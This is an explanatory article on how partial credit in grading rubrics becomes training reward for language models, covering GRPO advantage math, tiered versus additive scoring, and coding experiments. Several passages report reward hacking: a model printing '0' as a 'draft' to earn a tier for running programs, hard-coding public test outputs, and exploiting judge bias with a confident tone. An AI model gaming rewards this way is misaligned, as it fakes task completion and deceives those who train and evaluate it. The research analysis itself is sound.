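# Partial credit in grading rubrics and how optimization exploits it

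## How rubric grades become training rewards

A rubric is a written list of what a grader looks for in a piece of work and how much credit each item earns. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in AI, traces the idea to educational measurement. Developers of large language models use rubrics to test their models and, increasingly, to train them. In training, the grade becomes a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. Many rubrics give partial credit, which is any score between none and full. How a rubric awards that credit affects what the model learns, including whether it learns to finish a task or to collect points for part of it.

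### One question, scored three ways

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its training data with a question about what to do if someone is experiencing chest pain, along with a rubric of four weighted criteria.

Suppose a model gives two responses. Response A says only, "Call emergency services now and stay with the person." Response B explains that the pain may come from a heart attack, lists the warning signs that make it more urgent, and tells the reader to drive the person to an emergency department at once, but never mentions calling an ambulance. The table shows how both responses score on the four criteria. The original's negative weight for medication advice becomes a positive weight for avoiding that fault.

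| | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises immediate emergency evaluation for a possible heart attack | 2 | no | yes |
| Mentions calling emergency services | 2 | yes | no |
| Avoids unsafe medication instructions | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mentions warning signs that increase urgency | 1 | no | yes |
| **Binary score** | | 0 | 0 |
| **Additive score** | | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
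| **Tiered score** | | 0.5 | 0 |

Binary scoring gives either full credit or none. If full credit requires all four criteria, both responses tie at 0. Additive scoring sums the weights of the criteria met, which puts Response B ahead. Tiered scoring puts Response A ahead, because the grader places the whole response in one of three tiers: 1 for a complete and safe response, 0.5 for one that tells the reader to call for help but leaves out the reasons or the warning signs, and 0 for one that omits the call. The right ranking depends on medical judgment about ambulances and car journeys, which someone has to write into the rubric.

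### Two sources of partial credit

The 0.5 in the table is a tier on a single scale, and a person wrote a description of the work that earns it. The 0.71 is the sum of four yes-or-no verdicts, and nobody wrote a description of that score.

A rubric can therefore rule out partial credit on every criterion and still produce it overall. In *RuACT* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, the grading instructions allow a criterion to pass only if the response meets all of it, and state, "There is no partial credit." The training code then weights and combines the verdicts, so a response that meets half of the criteria can still receive an intermediate reward. Other designs allow partial credit both within and across criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) grades each of four weighted criteria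 at 0, 1 or 2 and sums the results. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), hard rules score 0 or 1 and broader principles score anywhere from 0 to 100, but the principles only affect the ranking of responses that satisfy the same number of hard rules.

The usual way to turn verdicts into one number is a normalized weighted sum: add the weights of the criteria that the response meets, and divide by the total weight. In symbols, with *w* for the weight of criterion *j* and *c* equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not,

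$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weight. The formula also accepts values of *c* between 0 and 1, so a tiered criterion that scores 1 out of 2 contributes half its weight. Some rubrics list faults with negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit equal to the size of the weight when the response avoids the fault.

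*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) builds on the point that what a rubric checks is a separate choice from how it combines the verdicts. Under additive scoring, meeting easy criteria can make up for failing an essential one. Conjunctive scoring multiplies the 0-or-1 verdicts within a group of criteria, so a response earns credit for the group only if it meets all of them. If the first two chest-pain criteria form a group worth four points, neither response earns those points, and Response A drops to 2/7 and Response B to 3/7. Response B stays ahead because the group scores are still added together.

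### From verdicts to a trained model

Humans cannot grade responses as fast as a training run produces them, so a second language model, the judge, does the grading. In the most common arrangement, the judge receives the prompt, one response and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. Ordinary code then applies the weights to these verdicts. Alternatively, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall rating.

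In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the judge's scores become rewards, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Most of the rubric experiments use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Older methods train an additional model to predict the expected reward, then compare each response's reward with that prediction. Instead of training this additional model, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. It then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

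The advantage is the number that expresses this comparison. It takes a response's reward, subtracts the group's mean, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Here *G* is the number of responses in the group. When the reward covers the whole response, every word in it receives the same advantage, so training makes its good and bad sentences all more likely or all less likely.

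Adding two responses to the chest-pain group shows how the scoring method affects training. Response C tells the person to rest and see a doctor in the morning, and meets only the criterion on medication (2/7, tier 0). Response D is a rewording of B, with the same scores. Under additive scoring, the group's mean is 4/7. B and D get an advantage of about +0.8, C gets −1.6, and A, whose score equals the mean, gets 0, so training pushes the model toward B. Under the tiers, A gets +1.7 and the other three get −0.6 each, so training pushes the model toward A. Under binary scoring, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

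### Why designers want partial credit

Reinforcement learning first worked well for language models on tasks with an answer key. A program can compare a final math answer with the known one, or run code against tests, and return 1 or 0. Medical advice and most professional writing have no answer key. One substitute is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, but its scores tend to depend too much on surface features like length and formatting.

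Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed the rubric as a middle way in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and much of the later work on rubric training builds on their method. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point to two forerunners: Constitutional AI, which used written principles to guide AI feedback in 2022, and a 2024 method that used written rules as rewards for safety. Gunjal and colleagues added a separate rubric for each prompt and used it directly as the reward. A strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer. The model in training then produced 16 responses to each prompt, a cheaper judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the model. Checking against an answer key is a special case of the same reward formula, with one criterion of weight 1.

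In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria by physicians, this version beat a judge that rated responses without a rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms. When Ahmadi and colleagues later tried both methods on heart-related questions, accuracy rose modestly, from 0.36 to 0.40 with the weighted sum and to 0.41 with the single rating. Their own reward, which gives more credit for meeting most of a long rubric than for meeting most of a short one, reached 0.50. All three methods give partial credit, so partial credit alone does not explain the difference. How the reward scales the credit also appears to matter.

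The case for partial credit is strongest on hard tasks, where binary rewards are sparse: they are zero for almost every attempt and give the model little to learn from. GRPO makes the problem acute, because a group in which every response earns the same reward has no spread and so no advantages. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

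$$s(p; G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. This chance peaks when the model succeeds half the time. For small *p* it is roughly *G* times *p*, so a prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts yields a useful group of eight only about 8 percent of the time. At one success in ten, Bansal and colleagues calculate, 43 percent of groups of eight still teach nothing. The prompts with the most left to learn are the likeliest to fall silent.

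Measurements support this, at least for small models. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports on a one-billion-parameter model trained on short Python problems using groups of four responses. Some of the failed programs were partly correct, but 83 percent of responses earned zero and 74 percent of groups gave no training signal.

Bansal and colleagues tested the remedy on a model that rewrites search queries. With a binary reward, scores varied within only 6.5 percent of groups. With a graded reward, which combined their rubric with a graded measure of the search results, that share rose to 44 percent, and the quality of the search results improved by up to 6 to 7 percent. These figures support the argument, with two reservations. First, more than half of the groups still tied under the graded reward, although the paper's theory is that such a reward almost always separates the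 attempts in a group. Second, the model failed on every attempt in only 18 percent of the binary groups. If the two measurements cover the same groups, most of the ties under the binary reward came from questions that the model already got right every time, where partial credit helps less.

Methods other than partial credit can also address groups in which every response gets the same reward. Larger groups are more likely to contain mixed results, though they take proportionally more computing. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) keeps the binary reward and drops the comparison with the group's average, so a correct response always counts +1 and an incorrect one −1. That restores a signal to uniform groups, but every failure still counts the same. Only a graded score can distinguish failed attempts by how close they came, and the benefit depends on whether it ranks them correctly.

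### Two kinds of probabilistic score

Probabilities offer another route to scores between 0 and 1, and the phrase "probabilistic scoring" covers two different practices.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that depends on both a model's answer and its stated confidence that the answer is correct. The reward starts at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means that the model does best, on average, by reporting its true confidence.

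The other practice uses the judge's probabilities. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities the judge gives to a positive and a negative verdict, and scores each criterion by the positive share. It does this because hard verdicts create ties and shrink the advantages, as the previous section explained. With probabilities, a response that the judge passes at 0.95 earns more than one it passes at 0.55. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on probabilities read from the internal states of a small judge. The trained model's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643, against 0.594 with a larger judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. The two judges differed in size and in how the researchers extracted their verdicts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using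 probabilities.

The first practice rewards a model for accurately estimating how reliable its answer is. The second rewards a response in proportion to the judge's confidence that it meets the criterion, so a vague response that leaves the judge undecided receives about half the criterion's weight, even though the rubric has no tier for half-met work.

### Training reward, reference score and reward hacking

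The training reward, the score that training raises, only approximates the quality that the designers want, because the rubric may leave things out and the judge may misread a response. A rise in training reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement, so researchers use stronger or independent graders to compute a reference score on the same responses. Mahmoud and colleagues use three leading models from different companies and count a criterion as met only when all three agree that it is. They treat this panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Because the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge, it can expose the judge's mistakes but not the rubric's omissions. To find those omissions, the researchers have responses graded without a rubric.

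Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not improve, or that harm, the intended quality. Definitions differ on where it begins. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when a model ends up worse, by the true measure, than the model training started from. Mahmoud and colleagues use a lower threshold. They track the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, which can grow even when overall quality has only stalled. The lower threshold is probably more useful for deciding when to stop a training run, because it detects the problem before the model has become worse.

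A coarser reward that ignores fine distinctions, such as a simple pass or fail, usually does not avoid the problem, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all possible ways for a model to behave, including random ones, this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant reward.

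## Why optimization gathers at score boundaries

A tiered rubric gives the same score to all responses within a tier, even though their quality varies. A small improvement therefore doesn't change the score of a response well inside a tier, but it substantially raises the score of one just below the next boundary. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so the position of the boundaries affects which improvements a model makes. Schools that concentrate on pupils near a pass mark respond to the same incentive.

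### The slope of a tiered reward

Suppose that a single number *q*, from 0 to 1, describes how good a response is. The rubric has boundaries *t*, and crossing boundary *k* adds credit *D*. The judge makes errors: it grades the true quality plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The chance that it places a response above a boundary is then Φ((*q* − *t*)/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding up the boundaries gives the expected reward:

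$$R(q) = \sum_k D_k\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{q - t_k}{s}\right).$$

The slope of this function is the expected reward that a small improvement earns, relative to the size of the improvement:

$$R'(q) = \sum_k \frac{D_k}{s}\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{q - t_k}{s}\right).$$

φ is the bell curve. Each boundary adds one bell-shaped bump to the slope, centred on the boundary, with an area equal to the credit jump. The table gives the slope for a rubric with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.8, each worth 0.5, and for binary scoring with its only boundary at 0.8, both with *s* = 0.1. The last column is for a reward equal to the quality.

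| Quality | Two boundaries | Binary | Reward equal to *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | below 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1 |

All three schemes award about one point of credit across the whole scale, so a steep stretch in one place means a flat stretch somewhere else. With two boundaries, an improvement at 0.4 earns nearly four times as much credit as the same improvement at 0.6. Binary scoring concentrates the incentive even more, at one harder boundary, and leaves a model at 0.4 with almost nothing to gain. Partial credit therefore adds a second boundary that a weaker model can reach, but the pull toward boundaries exists without it.

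Improvement above the last score boundary also earns no extra reward. *PAPO* (2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a binary reward for correct final answers. The share of responses with an advantage of zero rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent over the run, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time. A correct answer earned the same reward whether it came from a careful derivation or a lucky guess, so training did not favour better reasoning once the answers were right.

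A more accurate judge makes the incentive more uneven. Halving the noise *s* doubles the slope at each boundary to 4.0 and reduces the slope midway between them to 0.003. At twice the original noise, the slope is nearly even (1.1 at the boundaries and 1.2 midway), because the two equal bumps in slope merge into one when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Incentives therefore peak at the boundaries only when the boundaries are farther apart than that.

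Variation in the quality of the model's responses has the same smoothing effect. If quality on one prompt has standard deviation *v*, the average reward follows the same formula with √(*s*² + *v*²) in place of *s*. Setting *v* to 0.1 raises the binary slope at 0.4 from 0.001 to about 0.05. This is still small, but a model can cross a flat stretch because a few unusually good responses land near the boundary and training reinforces them.

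### When a trivial output beats an honest attempt

A low boundary helps only if reaching it takes real work. Suppose that a tier worth *c* also accepts some trivial output, such as a program with hard-coded answers. An honest attempt succeeds with probability *p* and earns 1. It crashes with probability *e* and earns nothing. Otherwise it reaches the tier and earns *c*. Its expected reward is

$$p + c\,(1 - p - e),$$

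while the trivial output earns *c* every time. Subtracting one from the other shows that the trivial output wins when

$$c\,e > p\,(1 - c).$$

The left side is the tier credit that attempts lose by crashing, and the right side is the extra credit they gain by succeeding. For *c* = 0.2, the trivial output scores higher on average when *e* is more than four times *p*. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts would therefore score higher with the trivial output if more than 20 percent of its attempts crash. For *c* = 0.5, the trivial output scores higher when crashes outnumber successes. Under binary scoring, *c* is 0, so the trivial output never scores higher than trying.

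Since *e* cannot exceed 1 − *p*, the trivial output can win under this condition only while *p* is below *c*. A designer could therefore avoid this by keeping the tier's credit below the model's current success rate. But partial credit is most useful when the success rate is close to zero, and at that point almost any tier is large enough to satisfy the condition.

The alternatives are to write the tier so that no trivial output qualifies, or to withdraw the credit later. Verma (2026) recommends a version of the second in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book that draws on training runs with one or a few graphics processors. The advice is to add partial credit when the reward stays at zero, then make the reward conditional on correctness once the model starts to exploit that credit. In one of the runs behind this advice, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while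 accuracy fell.

### What GRPO does to the size of a tier

The calculation above treats a tier of 0.2 as worth a fifth of a success. This is often untrue in GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, the best one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the best response earns 1 instead, the mean and standard deviation both grow fivefold, so the advantages stay the same.

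This happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share *p̂* of the group is correct, the correct responses get an advantage of √((1 − *p̂*)/*p̂*) and the incorrect ones get −√(*p̂*/(1 − *p̂*)). Neither expression contains the size of the reward, so both apply equally to a group split between 0 and 0.2. The same cancellation occurs in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), whose method multiplies the binary rewards for each prompt by a chosen factor, which GRPO's division then removes.

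A third reward value restores some of the difference. In a group of eight with one response at 0, six at 0.2 and one at 1, the mean is 0.275. The six responses in the 0.2 tier fall below the mean and have an advantage of −0.27, so training discourages them. If the successful response had also scored 0.2, all seven responses in the tier would have had an advantage of +0.38, and training would have encouraged them.

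Two other common methods skip the division. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) brought to language models, subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced, subtracts the average reward of the whole group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor. The table compares the advantages.

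| Rewards in the group | Response | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | the one at 0.2 | +1.73 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | the one at 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 0, six of 0.2, 1 | each at 0.2 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 0, six of 0.2, 1 | the one at 1 | +2.57 | +0.73 | +0.83 |

When no sampled output solves a hard prompt, GRPO reinforces reaching the partial-credit tier as strongly as it would reinforce a full solution. This is useful if the tier marks real progress, but it worsens the problem described in the previous section if a trivial output can reach the tier. The condition *ce* > *p*(1 − *c*) then no longer describes when training favors the trivial output.

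Suppose attempts succeed 5 percent of the time, crash 10 percent of the time, and otherwise earn a partial-credit tier of 0.2. Their expected reward is 0.22, so an honest attempt is a better choice than a trivial output that always earns 0.2. In a group of one trivial output and three attempts, the trivial output's advantage, averaged over all possible results, is −0.015 under Dr. GRPO, so training slowly discourages it. Under GRPO the average is about +0.07, so training encourages it. Most groups contain no success, and in those groups the trivial output either ties or scores slightly higher, a lead that GRPO magnifies when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Cutting the tier from 0.2 to 0.01 doesn't prevent this, because it barely changes the GRPO average.

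One training experiment is consistent with this. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. Early learning was faster than with a binary reward, by much more under GRPO than under RLOO. They suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards amplifies partly correct programs when fully correct ones are rare, but they did not test this explanation separately.

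### Whether the division helps on hard prompts

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the relative weight of hard prompts, even when every reward is 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick show that in that case the size of a GRPO update on one prompt equals the group's standard deviation, while the size of a Dr. GRPO update equals the square of the standard deviation. With one success among eight responses, GRPO's update is about two-thirds as large as it is for an even split, and Dr. GRPO's is less than half as large.

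Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight is a flaw. Liu, Chen and colleagues call it a "question-level difficulty bias" and designed Dr. GRPO partly to remove it, since it favours very easy questions as well as very hard ones. Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known success rates, it raises the share of the training signal that goes to prompts at the two extremes from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. When they simulated training on 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation reduced each prompt to a single adjustable success rate, so, unlike in a real model, progress on one prompt could not carry over to another.

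*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two views. The division enlarges differences between rewards, which is harmless or helpful when those differences reflect real differences in quality, but mostly enlarges noise when the rewards are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses when a reward model supplied continuous scores, and made little difference on mathematics with binary rewards. On this account, the division is riskier with partial credit than with binary rewards, because graded rewards can lie much closer together than 0 and 1.

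Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, put bounds on that risk. They trained models to answer Reddit requests for recommendations of films and other items, and compared the models' lists with people's replies. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the standard deviation varies by a factor of at most about 1.5 among groups that contain both rewards, so dividing by it changes little. With a fractional reward, equal to the share of people who had named a title, the distortion can reach a factor equal to the number of people. If only one list in a group scores, a title that one person in 40 suggested earns it the same advantage as a title that all 40 suggested. The researchers describe this distortion as a worst case. One run with the fractional reward became unstable, but another, with added control over the length of the lists, matched the 0-or-1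 version.

Forecasting provides a clearer example of harm. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to state probabilities for future events under two proper scoring rules, with and without the division. The division made the probabilities too extreme and steadily worse by both rules, but had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right.

A rough calculation shows how GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards distorts forecasts. Suppose the forecasts in a group are close together and the reward is the negative squared error. Higher forecasts get more reward when the event happens, so training pushes the forecast up. When the event does not happen, lower forecasts get more reward and training pushes the forecast down. Without the division, these pushes differ in size and balance at the true probability. The division makes them equal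 in size, so an event with a 70 percent chance produces 70 pushes up for every 30 down, and the forecast drifts toward certainty. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) chose Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, to keep the scoring rule on its original scale when training the forecasting models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

But dropping the division does not always help. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as under GRPO, but it failed to learn the format. Their method applies the division to each reward separately before adding the results. If one response in a pair meets no criteria, the difference in advantage is then larger when the other meets two criteria than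 when it meets one. Under ordinary GRPO, the difference is the same in both cases.

### Threshold pay in economics

Economists have studied the same incentives in pay schemes, where a bonus for meeting a sales target works like a score boundary. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, modelled an employer who sees only totals, such as revenue or profit, while an employee makes many decisions over time. The best pay scheme in their model is linear, meaning that each additional unit of the total earns the same amount. They attribute this partly to the range of strategies the employee can use to exploit a more complicated scheme. For instance, a salesperson who has met this month's target can hold back orders until next month.

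Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, reaches a similar conclusion for employees who choose their projects as well as how hard they work. If they can also take or insure against any fair gamble, proportional pay costs the employer no more than any other scheme that induces the same effort. A target gives someone just below it a reason to gamble and someone just above it a reason to play safe, whatever the employer would prefer.

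The slope formula shows the same incentive to gamble in a rubric. Under the binary scheme in the first table, a model that always produces quality 0.6 earns 0.02 on average. A model that produces quality 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half has the same average quality but earns 0.25, about eleven times as much. With boundaries at 0.4 and 0.8, both models earn 0.5 on average. The extra tier makes the scheme closer to linear and removes the advantage of gambling in the middle of the scale. This benefit of partial credit is separate from its help with sparse rewards. The incentive still remains below the first boundary, where a steady quality of 0.2 earns 0.01 and an even mix of 0 and 0.4 earns about 0.13.

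How far the economic results apply to language models depends on how many strategies a model can find. When an employee has few options, a scheme with well-placed thresholds can beat a linear one, and Diamond's argument explicitly requires a full range of choices. A language model can in principle write anything, but training reinforces only what it samples. The case for even, gradual credit is therefore probably stronger for capable models that explore widely than for small ones that keep producing similar responses.

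Even perfectly linear credit has a limit, because it rewards only what the rubric measures. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom extend their model to employees who divide their attention among several tasks, where higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. A rubric that rewards medical answers for including warning signs but not for being clear creates the same problem, wherever its score boundaries lie.

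### More than one kind of quality, and errors that a model can learn

The slope formula assumes that quality is a single scale, so a response that has passed 0.4 is closer to 0.8 than one that has not. Li, Liu and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on 392 programming tasks where no sampled program passed every test. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with a correct solution. Some programs were near misses that needed small repairs, and others took an approach that would not lead to a solution. Among the 318 tasks with both kinds, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss in 116, or 36.5 percent. In 57.4 percent of all 392 tasks, GRPO would have encouraged at least one program with a wrong approach and discouraged at least one near miss.

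A language model made these classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain, but reversals this common are a serious problem for the simple model. They mean that moving toward a lower boundary can lead away from the higher one. A model may reach the first tier with an approach that it would have to abandon to earn full credit.

According to *SSL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tiers help when responses with more partial credit also tend to move the model in the direction that raises its rate of full success. The method adds a tiered bonus to a binary reward. When the task is to click on part of a screen, a click outside the target earns nothing, and the tiers only rank correct clicks by their distance from the centre. In mazes and Sudoku puzzles, partly correct grids also earn credit. Tiers improved on the baselines across 12 benchmarks, including in comparisons with binary and continuous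 rewards, and matched ordinary GRPO using 40 percent of the samples. In these tasks a program can measure the distance from a known solution, which makes the condition easier to meet than it would be for an essay or medical advice.

The formula also assumes that grading errors are random. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that a reward model's errors may look random across a sample of responses but depend on features that the model being trained can learn to produce. In the formula, such an error adds a bias *b* to the quality that the judge perceives, so the term for each boundary becomes Φ((*q* + *b* − *t*)/*s*). Expected reward then rises as fast with *b* as with *q*, so training favours whichever the model can more easily learn to raise. At the 0.4 boundary in the first table, a more confident tone that raises the judge's impression by 0.05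 earns about 0.1 in reward, as much as a real improvement of the same size.

Reward hacking concentrates at score boundaries, as honest improvement does. A response well inside a tier gains little from flattering the judge, which may explain why coarse scores are sometimes harder to hack than continuous ones. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which studied training for empathetic dialogue, discrete rewards outperformed continuous ones from the same reward model, and hacking began later. This result comes from a single comparison, and any protection from coarse scores depends on where the boundaries fall.

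Viswanathan and colleagues derive the best position for a score threshold mathematically. Suppose that responses fall into classes of equal quality, and that the grader's errors are too small to make the scores of neighbouring classes overlap. A threshold midway between two classes then separates them perfectly, so equally good responses are treated alike. If the threshold instead runs through the middle of a class, half of all pairs of responses in that class receive different scores. Every response in the class is then borderline, and only the grader's error determines which ones pass. A model can learn to exploit that error.

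## Partial credit for code that does not fully work

Programming is a good place to study how models respond to partial credit, because software can run a program and record exactly what it does. Researchers have given partial credit to programs that run without errors, pass some of their tests, satisfy part of a formal proof, or reach a certain stage before failing. In one experiment, the model learned to collect the credit without solving the task, but in others, models learned more than they did under a binary reward.

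### A tier for programs that run

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write code in languages with relatively little training data, such as Lua, Fortran and OCaml. The models were trained on 5,369 competition problems from the website Codeforces, in which a program must read input and print the correct output. Normally, a program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

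In two extra runs, a program also earned 0.2 if it finished without an error but printed a wrong answer. Both runs trained the model Qwen3-4B to write Lua. The table shows how often a single program passed every test, on 105 Codeforces problems kept out of training and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems.

| Reward | Codeforces (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.8 | 23.0 |
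| 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6 | 20.2 |

During training, the average credit from the 0.2 tier rose faster than the credit from full solutions. In the responses the researchers inspected, the model often labeled its program a "draft" but wrote one that ignored the problem, such as a program that only printed "0". This trivial output, discussed in the previous section, scores higher on average than honest attempts when those attempts crash far more often than they succeed, which can easily happen when a small model writes in an unfamiliar language. The researchers also tried giving credit for passing the public tests, which the model can see in the problem statement, but models then tended to hard-code the expected outputs.

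The evidence of harm is stronger on Codeforces than on LiveCodeBench. Two repeats of the binary run scored 19.9 and 21.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, which overlaps with the scores of the partial-credit runs. The untrained model scored 11 percent there, so even training with the 0.2 tier improved the model. The result fits only the looser definition of reward hacking, because the model raised its reward with programs that did not attempt the problem but did not end up worse than it started.

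### Crediting the share of tests passed

A program's pass rate, the share of tests it passes, seems a better sign of progress than whether it runs. Li and colleagues, whose analysis of failed programs appeared in the previous section, compared a pass-rate reward with a binary one, with all other settings the same. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench for 768 updates, each using 64 problems and 16 programs per problem. They trained one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with both GRPO and RLOO.

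The table gives the results on 403 test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
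| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward never improved pass@1 by more than 0.3 points, and it lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons. A gap of two points is only about eight problems, so no single comparison is conclusive, but none of them shows the expected benefit of partial credit. The DeepSeek model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. Under GRPO, the outcomes differed on only 97 of the 3,521 training problems, and each reward produced the better outcome on about half of those.

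Rewarding the pass rate distinguished between failed programs, but this did not help the model find full solutions. After the researchers set aside groups in which every program had the same score, 47.2 percent of the remaining programs had an intermediate score, and 77.5 percent of the groups contained at least three different scores. They therefore ruled out the explanation that the pass rate was almost binary because programs tend to pass either all of the tests or none.

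To see why, the researchers took an early checkpoint of the DeepSeek model and the 392 unsolved problems from the previous section. For each problem, they applied one small GRPO update and measured whether it made a known correct solution more likely. With the pass-rate reward, the effect was close to zero. When they added a correct program to the group, the update made the known solution noticeably more likely. A single reference solution can't represent every correct program, but partial credit should help most on unsolved problems, and here it gave the model little useful direction.

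Updates from individual programs often conflicted. One task was to compute a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original grid, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that divided very large integers passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the correct method but contained a logical error, and it passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward encouraged the slow program and discouraged the nearly correct one.

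The previous section reported such conflicts in 57.4 percent of tasks, but that figure depends heavily on which model classifies the programs. When GPT-5.4 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the classifier, the share fell to between 21.5 and 26.6 percent, depending on the instructions. The evidence that pass rates misrank programs varies less with the classifier. Among tasks with both near misses and wrong approaches, the best wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss 29 to 37 percent of the time with either classifier.

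Li and colleagues also tried two ways to repair the reward, both with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. Giving more weight to difficult tests produced a pass@1 of 40.4 and a pass@16 of 55.3, no better than the ordinary pass rate. The other method used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the rest, which resembles Verma's advice to withdraw partial credit later in training. It produced a pass@1 of 40.6 and a pass@16 of 57.8. This avoided the loss in pass@16 but was almost the same as using the binary reward throughout, perhaps because the model already solved enough problems to learn from a binary reward.

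### Correcting for the number of easy tests

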